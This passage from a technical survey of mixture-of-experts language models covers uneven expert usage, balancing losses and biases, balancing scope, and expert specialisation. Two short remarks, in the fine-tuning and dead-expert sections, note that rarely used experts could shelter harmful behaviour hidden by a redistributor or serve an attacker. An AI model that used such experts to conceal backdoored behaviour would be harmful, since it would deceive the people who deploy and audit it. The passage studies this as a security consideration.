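This gives 2.63 bits in the example, compared with 3 for a perfectly even spread. Equivalently, the layer is as spread out as one that used about 6.2 experts ($2^{2.63}$) equally.

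Two loads can have the same ratio of maximum to mean even when one is spread much less evenly across experts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) constructs two loads over 16 experts, both with a ratio of about 5.07. In the first, one expert gets 31.67 per cent of the work and the other 15 divide the rest. In the second, three experts get 31.67 per cent each, which leaves 5 per cent for the other 13. The coefficient of variation is roughly 1.05 for the first load and 1.95 for the second. The second load also ran more slowly at all four sizes tested, although the measurements overlapped at some of them.

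### Usage in released models

*MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026) counted expert selections in three older open-weight models on ten datasets, including Wikipedia text, maths problems and code. The table gives averages over the ten datasets. An expert counts as cold here if it received less than half of an even share of the selections.

| Model | Routed experts (N) | Selected (K) | Shared experts | Coefficient of variation within a layer | Cold experts | Selections that go to the busiest quarter |
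|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 0.87 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 0.51 | 11.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 60 | 4 | 4 | 0.37 | 5.2% | 37.4% |

Manzoni attributes the differences to shared experts, which leave less work to be spread unevenly across the routed experts. The order of the three models fits this explanation, but three models are too few to confirm it because they also differ in size, training data and balancing method.

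Manzoni's conclusion that the balancing loss evens out each expert's total by letting it dominate in different layers also looks doubtful. When Manzoni adds up the counts over all layers by expert number, the coefficient of variation falls to between 0.08 and 0.22, which is 4.0 to 4.9 times lower than within a layer. But experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks, and adding up unrelated loads from L layers makes the total look more even by a factor of about $\sqrt{L}$. For models with 16, 24 and 27 layers that factor is 4.0, 4.9 and 5.2, close to the reported 4.0, 4.9 and 4.9. The drop is probably just an effect of averaging, and only the figures within a layer describe how the router behaves.

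Expert use usually becomes more uneven in deeper layers. On Spider, a set of database query-writing exercises, OLMoE's coefficient of variation rises from 0.81 in its first layer to 1.63 in its twelfth, and its share of cold experts rises from 25 to 55 per cent. In the other two models, unevenness also roughly doubles from the early layers to the most uneven ones.

Load is no more even in a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TopoEP*, measured it in all 48 layers on mathematics and on code. The busiest expert's load averaged 7.34 times the mean on mathematics and 7.08 times on code. With an even split, each expert would run on 6.25 per cent of tokens, so the busiest expert in a typical layer ran on about 45 per cent. In the most extreme layer, on mathematics, the busiest expert's load was 12.93 times the mean, out of a possible 16, so it ran on about four in five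 tokens.

Which experts are busiest also changes quickly. From one small batch to the next, 15.9 per cent of a layer's eight busiest experts were replaced on mathematics and 20.0 per cent on code. *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025) found that a few experts in one layer of Meta's Llama 4 had more than 16 times the average load.

Usage can also depend on whether the model is reading or writing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss can use the same experts to read unrelated prompts. The researchers used a single handwritten paragraph to choose 12 experts per layer and removed the others. Doing this in the last two layers raised the model's prediction error on prompts about four different topics by less than 10 per cent. It harmed the model's predictions of its own answers much more, because expert use diverged as the answers unfolded. Removing the markers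 that set off a chat message reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model without gpt-oss's reasoning format, did not show it to a comparable degree. Testing with prompts alone could therefore make some experts look unused even though the model's answers depend on them.

### Even over the training mix, uneven on one task

Developers balance the load over a mixture of text, so the load can be even across the whole mixture but uneven within each subject. For example, a model might have four experts and a training set with equal amounts of code, law, medicine and fiction. The router selects one expert per token, sending 70 per cent of each subject to a different expert and 10 per cent to each of the other three. Every expert gets 25 per cent of the whole mixture, but on code alone, one expert gets 70 per cent and the rest get 10 per cent each. The coefficient of variation of the load is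 therefore zero over the whole mixture and 1.04 on code.

Manzoni's counts show the same pattern in OLMoE. For each dataset, Manzoni identified the busiest 16 of the 64 experts in every layer, then measured the overlap between datasets as the number of experts in both groups divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.83 between two sets of programming exercises, MBPP and CodeAlpaca, but only 0.13 between MBPP and Wikipedia text. Two groups of 16 drawn at random would overlap by about 0.14, so knowing which experts are busiest on MBPP's Python exercises is almost no help in predicting which are busiest on Wikipedia.

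The router can spread text that is rare in training especially unevenly across experts, because such text hardly affects their average usage. If a language makes up a thousandth of the training tokens, the router could send all of that language's tokens to the same experts and change each expert's overall usage by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Bar Joseph and colleagues looked for this in Hebrew, using translated pairs of texts. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, usage entropy was between about 5.0 and 5.5 bits in most layers for both Hebrew and English, out of a maximum of 7. That is equivalent to using 32 to 45 of the 128 experts evenly. Usage was usually a little more even for English than for Hebrew, but in the final layers the entropy for Hebrew dropped sharply. They saw the same drop in Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model with a different architecture, and a similar one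 in Japanese.

They call this a deep-layer routing collapse. But English tokens still use many of the experts in that layer that Hebrew tokens do not, so those experts are underused for Hebrew rather than dead.

### What fine-tuning does to usage

Further training can bring underused experts back into use. Bar Joseph and colleagues continued training both models on 60 per cent Hebrew and 40 per cent English text, with a small load-balancing loss. Hebrew then used more experts than English, and used them more evenly, in most layers. The drop in the last layers disappeared in Nemotron and shrank in Qwen. In the Japanese comparison, fine-tuning on examples of good answers left most of the imbalance in the deepest layers, while continued training on broader text largely corrected it.

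Narrow data should concentrate training on fewer experts. If every example is a maths problem, the experts that already handle mathematics receive most of the gradient, which can lead the router to choose them even more often. The fine-tuning method that He and colleagues propose is designed to encourage this concentration. It lowers the selection bias of experts that are less useful for the target task, so the router chooses them less often, while a few experts that always run take over some of what those experts had learned.

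Manzoni's fine-tuning experiments suggest that experts rarely used on a task contribute little to learning it. Manzoni trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, either on all the routed experts or only on the busiest quarter in each layer. Across two models and three tasks, the average results differed by less than one percentage point. On maths problems with OLMoE, adapters on a random quarter of experts did 2.5 points worse than adapters on the busiest quarter. Manzoni measured usage only before training, so the experiments do not show how much fine-tuning changed it.

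An expert that is rarely used on the new task can therefore keep nearly the same weights through fine-tuning. This helps preserve knowledge the model may need later, but it would also preserve anything harmful that a redistributor had hidden in that expert.

### Whether any experts are dead

Dead experts occur in small experiments. *Robust Experts* trained image classifiers with eight experts in a layer and found that some experts received almost no inputs, even with a standard balancing loss. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that small language models often had permanently unused experts if training began with more than one expert per token. But the outcome depended on the schedule. A model with 256 experts per layer had no dead experts when training began with two experts per token and later moved to four.

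It is harder to establish whether a large released model has any experts that never run. If an expert never runs in a sample of 100,000 independent tokens, its usage on that kind of text is probably below 0.003 per cent. But the expert may still be used often on text the sample left out, such as Hebrew, legal contracts or some programming language. A cold expert in Manzoni's table is used far more than this threshold, and may still get almost half of an even share of tokens.

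Most of the evidence suggests that how unevenly released models use their experts depends largely on the task. The most used experts change with the dataset, and in the Hebrew experiments, more training brought neglected experts into use. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes severe collapse as unlikely in the second stage of pre-training. It compared three ways of setting the selection biases in that stage and found almost identical training losses. This evidence is indirect, because a few dead experts among hundreds might not noticeably affect the loss.

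Some of the unevenness persists across tasks, however. *XPERT* (2026) found experts in OLMoE that were heavily used on program code, scientific papers and instructions alike, including three in the first layer and five in the eighth. *Patterns behind Chaos* found that some experts in Llama 4 were heavily used across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while other heavily used experts varied by subject. Experts that are always heavily used leave fewer selections for the rest, so some of the others are probably rarely used on most text. That is enough for an attacker who needs a rarely used expert, even if the expert is not dead.

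## How training keeps the load even

Without correction, a router tends to send more and more tokens to the experts it already uses most. Developers mainly counter this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises uneven use, or by giving each expert an adjustable bias that shifts the router's selections. Some models use both. Both methods even out the load over a particular body of text, whose size and variety affect what the experts learn.

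### The balancing loss

The most direct approach would be to penalise uneven load itself. Let $f_i$ be the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert i, assuming for now that each token goes to one expert. The sum of the squares of these shares is smallest when every share is 1/N. Training cannot minimise this sum directly because $f_i$ is calculated by counting selections, and no gradient passes through the selection step. *Skywork-MoE* (2024) notes that developers therefore need a smooth substitute for the count.

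Shazeer and colleagues used the random noise in their router's scores to get a smooth estimate of each expert's load. The noise gave every expert some probability of being among the top K for a token, and they added up each expert's probabilities over a batch to get the estimate. Their balancing loss was the squared coefficient of variation of these estimates across experts.

Google's GShard used a simpler substitute, which does not depend on noise. As *Efficient and Interpretable Grammatical Error Correction with Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains, it started from the mean square of the load and replaced one of the two factors $f_i$ with the expert's mean routing probability over the T tokens of the batch:

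$$P_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i(x_t)$$

Switch Transformer kept the product but rescaled it so that its value under even routing would not depend on the number of experts. This gives the usual form of the loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the term's weight relative to the prediction loss. *ST-MoE* (2022) used 0.01, which was large enough to balance the load without overwhelming the main task. When K is more than 1, developers usually divide the counts by K so that the shares still add up to 1.

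Take four experts and K = 1, and leave out $\alpha$. If every $f_i$ and every $P_i$ is 0.25, the loss is

$$4 \times 4 \times (0.25 \times 0.25) = 1$$

If expert 1 gets 70 per cent of the tokens and the others 10 per cent each, and the mean probabilities are the same, it is

$$4 \times (0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2) = 2.08$$

Training treats the counts $f_i$ as constants, so the loss can change the router only through $P_i$. With a softmax, the gradient on one token's score for expert j is

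$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial h_j} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\, p_j \Bigl( f_j - \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i p_i \Bigr)$$

The sum in the brackets is the average load of the experts, weighted by this token's own probabilities. Training lowers an expert's score if its load is above that average and raises it if its load is below. For a token with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.52. Without the factor $\alpha/T$, the gradient is 0.504 for expert 1 and −0.168 for each of the others. Training therefore changes all four scores, including those of the three experts that did not run on the token.

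### A low loss with an uneven load

The loss can also be low when the load is very uneven. If every $P_i$ is 0.25, the loss is

$$4 \times 0.25 \times (f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4) = 1$$

whatever the shares are, because they always add up to 1. Suppose expert 1 wins every token narrowly, with a probability of 0.26. It then does all the work, yet the loss is only 1.04.

The loss can fall below 1. Suppose the router gives four experts nearly equal probabilities for 70 per cent of the tokens, but expert 1's is always slightly higher, so all of these tokens go to it. The router divides the remaining tokens equally among the other three experts, giving the chosen expert a probability close to 1 each time. The mean probabilities are then about 0.175 for expert 1 and 0.275 for each of the others, and the loss is about 0.82. A developer who watched only the loss would think this layer was better balanced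 than one with perfectly even loads.

Microsoft Research ran into this problem while training a model with 96 experts per layer, of which one runs on each token. Its *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) shows that in the first layer, the busiest expert received close to three times an even share of tokens and the least busy received almost none. The balancing loss was still near its ideal value because the mean probabilities had become almost uniform. In layer 52, the loss was equally low because the loads were even, as intended, while the probabilities were uneven.

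According to the report, this happened because making the probabilities uniform lowers the loss as effectively as evening out the loads. That is probably only part of the cause, because the gradient formula shows that the loss still pushes against an overloaded expert when the probabilities are uniform. With a load of 0.7, for example, the term in brackets is 0.45. Something else, perhaps the prediction loss, must have offset that push, and the small coefficient of 0.001 would have made this easier.

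Microsoft addressed this by running more experts per token in the first eight layers, from eight experts in the first two of these layers down to two in the last two. It switched these layers to one expert per token for the last tenth of training. The loads stayed much more even, and the switch lowered performance only slightly. After another 200 billion tokens, a version that had switched used about a quarter fewer active parameters and scored 63.53 per cent on the MMLU exam, against 63.69 per cent for one that had not.

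### A bias for each expert

The balancing loss also has a cost. It changes the router's weights for reasons unrelated to predicting text, and a large coefficient can make the model worse. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed the alternative that DeepSeek later used in V3. After every batch, they lower the selection bias $b_i$ of each overloaded expert and raise that of each underused one:

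$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{N} - f_i\right)$$

The bias starts at zero, changes by a fixed amount u at each update, and receives no gradient. It affects which experts run but not their gate weights.

The table applies this rule to the four-expert example for two updates, with a step of 0.001.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first batch | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
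| Bias after the first update | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of the second batch | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bias after the second update | −0.002 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The first update reduces expert 1's lead over every other expert by 0.002. We assume that a fifth of the tokens in the second batch score expert 1 above expert 2 by less than 0.002, so they now go to expert 2. One of them might have sigmoid scores of 0.600 for expert 1 and 0.599 for expert 2. The biases change these to 0.599 and 0.600, so expert 2 runs, but the model still calculates expert 2's gate weight from its original score of 0.599. Expert 2 now has more than an even share of the tokens, so the second update returns its bias to zero.

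Real routers rarely have so many near ties, so balancing takes longer. If expert 1 leads by 0.1 on a token, moving that token to another expert takes about 50 updates in the same direction. The step is also the same size however large the imbalance, so an expert with 26 per cent of the tokens has its bias changed by as much as one with 70 per cent. Wang and colleagues tried making the step proportional to the imbalance, which evened out the load slightly more but did not improve the model. A fixed step of 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly early in training, and one of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later.

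The update uses the previous batch's loads so that later tokens cannot influence where earlier ones go. Expert-choice routing allows this influence, and Wang and colleagues calculate that it could leak about 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token, in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two experts per token.

The researchers compared the two balancing methods in models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Compared with the balancing loss, the bias reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. The effect on the load was much bigger. In the smaller model, the busiest expert received on average 72 per cent more than an even share of a validation set with the balancing loss, and 4 per cent more with the bias.

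Later comparisons gave mixed results on model quality. Teng and colleagues found that a model of 10.3 billion parameters had an average benchmark score of 0.643 with the bias and 0.663 with the balancing loss. They adjusted the bias in steps of 0.01, ten times the size Wang and colleagues recommend, but the bias also did worse in a smaller model with steps of 0.001. Sun found the bias better with 16 experts and slightly worse with 64.

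Li and colleagues varied both methods across a large set of training runs. With up to 128 experts, no setting was clearly best, though a balancing loss that was too weak, with no bias, was the worst choice at every scale. With more experts, updating the biases in steps of 0.001 made the models worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the step was too coarse. This is plausible if the scores come from a softmax, because the average score with 512 experts is then about 0.002, and each update moves an expert's bias by half that amount.

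Neither the balancing loss nor the bias keeps the load even in every batch. In the most unbalanced batch Sun recorded in each training run of the 64-expert model, the busiest expert received 3.4 times the mean load with the balancing loss and 3.7 times with the bias. With Sun's own method, which approximates the best balanced assignment for each batch, the figure was 1.2 times. That run also took 14 per cent less time than the one with the balancing loss and gave a slightly lower perplexity. But the method uses scores from the current batch, including those of later tokens, which Wang and colleagues set out to avoid. Sun tested it only on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters.

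The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect the load. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) studies biases of this kind and reports that Muon, a recent optimiser, makes it harder to keep the load even in the first such layer. Microsoft had trouble balancing the same layer with a different optimiser and a balancing loss, so the layer may be hard to balance for reasons that neither the biases nor the loss addresses.

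### Limiting the size of the scores

Many developers add another term, the router z-loss, which is easy to confuse with the balancing loss. *ST-MoE* introduced it to make training more stable. For a batch of T tokens it is

$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x_t)}\Bigr)^2$$

This loss grows when the raw scores become large. Large scores are a problem because computers round large numbers more coarsely, and the softmax can turn a small rounding error into a noticeable change in probability.

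The z-loss neither measures the load nor evens it out. For the raw scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 used earlier, the z-loss is 6.6. Adding 10 to all four scores raises it to 158 but leaves the softmax, and therefore the routing, unchanged. If the scores are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 on every token, expert 1 gets all the tokens, yet the z-loss is only 2.0. Li's survey likewise distinguishes the loss that controls numerical stability from the one that controls how much each expert is used.

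### How much text the balance covers

Both balancing methods depend on the shares $f_i$, and the developer has to decide which tokens to count. In large training runs, each processor handles a micro-batch of perhaps a few texts at a time. The global batch is all the micro-batches used for one update of the weights. Common training software calculated the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and averaged the results.

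This choice changes what the loss penalises. In the earlier example of code, law, medicine and fiction, the router sends 70 per cent of each subject's tokens to one expert, a different one for each subject. The load is even over the global batch, so the loss is 1. If each micro-batch contains only one subject, and the router's mean probabilities match the shares of tokens sent to each expert, the loss is 2.08 in each micro-batch. Training would then push the router to spread each subject over all four experts, although the total load was already even.

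In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Their method adds up the expert counts from all processors before calculating the loss. If the processors cannot cover the global batch at once, it accumulates the counts over several steps. The table compares the narrowest and widest scopes in each experiment, measured by the number of 4,096-token sequences counted together.

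| Total parameters | Training tokens | Balancing method | Narrow scope | Perplexity | Wide scope | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B | 120B | Loss | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4B | 120B | Bias | 4 | 8.521 | 512 | 8.080 |
| 3.4B | 400B | Loss | 4 | 7.347 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15B | 400B | Loss | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43B | 120B | Loss | 8 | 5.862 | 128 | 5.779 |

The wider scope was better every time. In the largest model, it also raised the MMLU score from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent. A narrow scope hurt the bias method even more than the loss method, so differences in scope may explain some of the disagreement over which method is better.

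A wider scope seems to help mainly because it covers more varied text. It also counts more tokens, which makes the estimate of the load less noisy, but this appears to matter little. Qiu and colleagues tested this by measuring the load on a random sample of the global batch with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch. Weakening the micro-batch loss to half its usual coefficient helped much less, lowering perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154.

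The scope of balancing matters most early in training. Over 100,000 steps, micro-batch balancing gave a perplexity of 7.383 and global balancing gave 7.199. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing after 10,000 steps gave 7.283. Waiting for the first tenth of training therefore lost nearly half of the possible gain, which fits earlier findings that routing choices settle early.

Global balancing slowed training of the largest model by 5.8 per cent, mostly because the load within individual micro-batches became less even and some processors had to wait for others. Adding a micro-batch loss with one hundredth of the weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6 per cent and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

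*GRIN* (2024) already counted loads across processors, but it presented this as a convenience of its training system and did not measure the effect separately. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances over the global batch. This fits measurements of Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, where the busiest expert in a typical layer processed about 45 per cent of tokens. A global loss permits such concentration as long as text on other subjects evens out the load across the batch.

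According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model's training adjusts the biases based on the load across the whole batch and uses a balancing loss with a very small coefficient to discourage extreme imbalance within any one sequence.

### What balancing costs in specialisation

If every text has to use all the experts equally, no expert can concentrate on one subject. When Qiu and colleagues balanced the load within each micro-batch, no expert ran on more than 15 per cent of the tokens in their code and mathematics tests. When they balanced it globally, many experts ran on more than 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens. Different kinds of Chinese text also shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were among the busiest for code.

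Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, looked for a cause inside the router. They start from a property of the gradients. Just as the router takes the dot product of the hidden state x with the row $e_i$, expert i's own first step takes dot products of x with the rows $w_{i,k}$ of its input matrices. When the prediction loss trains both on a token, the gradients therefore have the same direction:

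$$\nabla_{e_i} L = c_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = d_{i,k}\, x$$

Only the numbers $c_i$ and $d_{i,k}$ differ. If the softmax comes after selection, as in the paper's models, experts that did not run get no gradient from the token. Each router row and its expert therefore accumulate updates from the same tokens. The paper calls this geometric coupling.

The paper reports signs of this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On 1,000 Wikipedia titles, a higher router score for a selected expert went with a stronger response in that expert's first step. To test whether the experts use what the router's direction picks out, the researchers removed the part of the selected experts' input that lay along that direction, in one layer of OLMoE at a time. They didn't change which experts ran or their gate weights. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss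 by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing other directions taken from the same experts.

A balancing loss disturbs the separate records because it sends every router row a gradient along x for every token. To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of 1 billion parameters each from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens. Each model had nine mixture-of-experts layers, and each layer had two shared experts and 64 routed experts, six of which ran per token. One model used only biases, and the other used a balancing loss and a z-loss.

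They compared the router rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With the two losses, the average similarity between rows was 0.63 in the first and fifth layers and 0.57 in the ninth. With biases, it was 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 in the same layers. They conclude that the balancing loss makes router rows nearly three times as similar.

The experiment cannot show how much of this comes from the balancing loss, because the z-loss was also used in only one of the models. There is some reason to suspect the z-loss, since it usually pushes all the scores down together and can therefore shift all the rows in a common direction. Under plain gradient descent, the balancing loss cannot do this, though it can shrink the differences between the rows. Its gradients on a token's scores always add up to zero, as in the earlier example, where 0.504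 for expert 1 cancelled three times −0.168. The models were trained with AdamW, which rescales each gradient separately, so the cancellation is not exact in practice.

Greater similarity also isn't necessarily harmful. If all rows contain the same extra component, it adds the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the top K nor the softmax. The effect on prediction was small. The model with the two losses had a training perplexity of 15.09, compared with 15.01 for the one with biases and 15.03 for a third model, which added DeepSeek's sequence-wise loss to the biases.

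Ahrac and colleagues also replaced the trained router with a running average of the hidden states each expert had received, and sent each token to the experts whose averages were most similar to its hidden state. With biases to even out the load, the busiest expert received 4 per cent more tokens than an even share. Perplexity was 15.40, which is 2.6 per cent worse than with a trained router. Much of what a router learns may therefore amount to such averages. The loss in quality was greatest on rare tokens and disappeared on the most common ones.

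All these comparisons come from a single small configuration. Qiu and colleagues tested larger models and found clearer effects on quality. Their results suggest that specialisation depends more on the scope over which the load is balanced than on whether a loss or a bias is used to balance it.

### Where the balance does not hold

A developer who balances loads over the global batch accepts uneven loads on individual subjects. Even a balancing loss applied to every sequence discourages uneven loads without preventing them. Wang and colleagues found that when biases were used for balancing, loads became more even as the model processed more text together in a batch. A server that handles only a few requests at a time will therefore probably have more uneven loads than those measured in training.

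Fine-tuning changes the text the model is trained on and can also change the router. If the developer keeps a balancing loss while training on one narrow task, the loss pushes the router to spread that task's tokens across all the experts, including those that had specialised in something else. Without the loss, the router can come to favour a few experts more strongly. Qiu and colleagues studied only pre-training, and Li's survey lists keeping the router stable during later training as an open problem.

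Once the model is in use, the balancing loss no longer applies, and biases learned in training normally stay fixed. These biases correct for how often each expert was favored on average across the training text, which may be very different from the text users send. DeepSeek therefore uses separate measures to even out the load on its servers.

Large differences in score can also easily outweigh fixed biases. Suppose an unusual input gives expert 1 a sigmoid score of 0.9 on every token and no other expert more than 0.3. Even if the biases put expert 1 at a disadvantage of 0.1, it still ranks far above the others, so it runs on every token of that input, no matter how balanced its load was in training.

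## What experts specialise in, and whether rarely used ones can be removed

An expert may run on few tokens because it contributes little, or because it handles something that seldom comes up. The difference matters to operators, who have to keep every expert in memory and could free much of that memory by removing those that contribute little. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what an expert does, which is harder to establish than how often it runs.

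### What usage shows about an expert

The usual way to look for specialisation is to compare the tokens an expert receives with the text as a whole. *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of what routers respond to, uses the ratio

$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

where $p(u)$ is the share of all tokens that come from source u, and $p(u \mid E_i)$ is that source's share of the tokens expert i receives. If code makes up 20 per cent of the text and 30 per cent of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the expert has no preference for code, however busy it is. Researchers can calculate the same ratio for languages or for single vocabulary items, and repeat it in every layer.

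*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) makes a similar correction, because words such as "the" and "of" dominate almost any sample of tokens. It scores each expert against the average for its layer, so an expert that receives the layer's usual mixture of tokens scores zero. Its categories come from clustering the vectors that the model uses to choose its output words, rather than from human subject headings.

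An expert that seems to specialise in a subject may only be responding to certain tokens. An expert selected for indentation and the Python keyword "def" will look like a code expert even if it responds to nothing else in programs. Researchers can check for this by putting the same token in different contexts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* did this in gpt-oss-20b with the word "apple", once in everyday text and once in a programming context. The selected experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. An earlier open model, OpenMoE, had appeared to route tokens with little regard to context, which the paper attributes to too little training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports an even stronger effect of context in a model with extremely small experts, where 86 per cent of the experts selected for a token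 changed when it appeared in another context.

Even a clear preference shows only which tokens an expert receives. The expert's output might be tiny, or nearly the same as another expert's. *The Expert Strikes Back* therefore adds a second score, based on which words an expert's output makes more likely. This score works only from the middle layers onwards, because hidden states in the early layers do not correspond well to words in the vocabulary.

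The other test is to switch the expert off and see what the model gets wrong. DeepSeek has used a version of this to check for redundancy, on the reasoning that a model whose experts differ should suffer more when it loses the top ones. But the router replaces a missing expert with the next one in its ranking. In the four-expert example used earlier, removing expert 2 brings in expert 3, and the output becomes

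$$y = 0.750\,E_1(x) + 0.250\,E_3(x)$$

Switching off one expert at a time can make a whole group look dispensable. If experts 2 and 3 compute nearly the same thing, removing either one alone hardly changes the model's output, but removing both could severely damage its performance.

### Similar hidden states, similar experts

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* explains much of the pattern from the router's arithmetic. Since each score is a dot product, the scores of two tokens x and x′ for expert i differ by

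$$h_i(x) - h_i(x') = (x - x') \cdot e_i$$

Tokens with nearly equal hidden states therefore get nearly equal scores, and usually go to the same experts unless two experts' scores are almost tied. If the model represents two mathematics texts in similar ways, they will share experts even if the router has learned no rule about mathematics. The paper reports this relation between hidden states and scores in all five models tested.

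Two tokens that go to the same expert may have very little in common. Mixtral's router has only eight rows, so two hidden states can differ in thousands of independent directions without changing its scores.

The same paper shows that expert usage depends on more than subject. In its experiment, three mixture-of-experts models processed solutions that 60 different models had written for 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, the paper lists the experts that handled 80 per cent of the tokens. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60 per cent of these experts, roughly as many as one model's solutions to two different problems. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model shared far more. The way a solution was written seems to have affected routing at least as much as the problem it solved.

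### From Mixtral to smaller experts

In the first widely read study of expert specialisation in an open-weight model, Jiang and colleagues measured what fraction of each Mixtral expert's tokens came from different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes scientific papers and program code. According to *RouterInterp*, they found little systematic variation and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

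The technical reports on two later models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, showed that text from different fields used noticeably different experts, and Manzoni's later counts in OLMoE agree. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests that Mixtral is an exception because its experts started as copies of one dense network, which would have made them alike from the beginning. The paper did not examine Mixtral's training process, so this explanation is a guess.

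Another possible explanation is the size of the experts. A Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons, which are the entries in its expanded vector. Each layer has only eight experts, so each one has to cover a lot of unrelated material. The smaller experts that DeepSeek introduced can specialise more narrowly.

*RouterInterp* examines the possibility that an expert serves many small, unrelated domains. Suppose a text collection has equal amounts of scientific papers, code, medical records and fiction, and an expert runs only on years in brackets in the papers, loop counters in the code, the endings of drug names in the records and surnames after "Mr" in the fiction. If each of these supplies a quarter of the expert's tokens, each source has the same share of those tokens as it has of the collection. The expert's ratio is then 1 for every source, although it is highly selective. When *RouterInterp*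 measured experts' preferences for parts of the Pile, most were close to or below 1, as expected if experts work this way. The paper acknowledges that the result would also fit experts that divide text by syntax.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts. They gave each neuron a score for each domain d:

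$$I = \sqrt{\sum_{x \in d} \bigl[g(x)\,a(x)\bigr]^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w \rVert$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's value on a token, $g(x)$ is its expert's gate weight (zero if the expert does not run), and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the vector through which the neuron affects the output. A neuron scores highly if it adds a lot to the layer's output on that domain.

The researchers tested six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on text about mathematics, medicine and code, as well as chat and Chinese text. For each kind of text, they selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would have shared about 6 per cent.

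Part of this overlap arises because the same experts run, since neurons in unselected experts score zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated how much two sets would overlap if each expert contributed the same number of neurons as it actually did, but chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average, so domains differ in which neurons matter within an expert as well as in which experts run.

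Only 13 to 23 per cent of experts held a disproportionate number of a given domain's own neurons, but together they held 66 to 83 per cent of those neurons. The router selected these experts more often for that domain than for the others. Their combined share of selections was 26 percentage points higher in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but less than 4 points higher in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B.

An expert can hold neurons for several domains and still run more often on one of them, so a researcher can find preferences without finding clean divisions. This partly explains why earlier studies disagreed. Common tokens account for some of the sharing between domains. But when Zhou and colleagues looked only at tokens that appear in every domain, most of the difference between domains remained, which suggests that the experts were not specialising by vocabulary alone.

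The figures for the two Qwen models do not fit the idea that shared experts free the routed ones to specialise. Qwen1.5-MoE has four shared experts and showed the weakest preferences, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has none and showed the strongest. But the two models also differ in age, size and training, so comparing them cannot establish whether shared experts help the routed ones specialise. How the developers balanced the load may matter more, since Qiu and colleagues had already found that balancing over small batches suppresses specialisation.

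Specialisation inside experts also takes longer to settle than routing does. Between consecutive saved versions of OLMoE in pre-training, the ranking of whole experts by importance barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.990. The ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.939. Between the first and last saved versions, the correlation for neurons was only 0.337. Later training for chat left both rankings almost unchanged, though they shifted somewhat more when the base model was first fine-tuned on examples.

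### The standing committee

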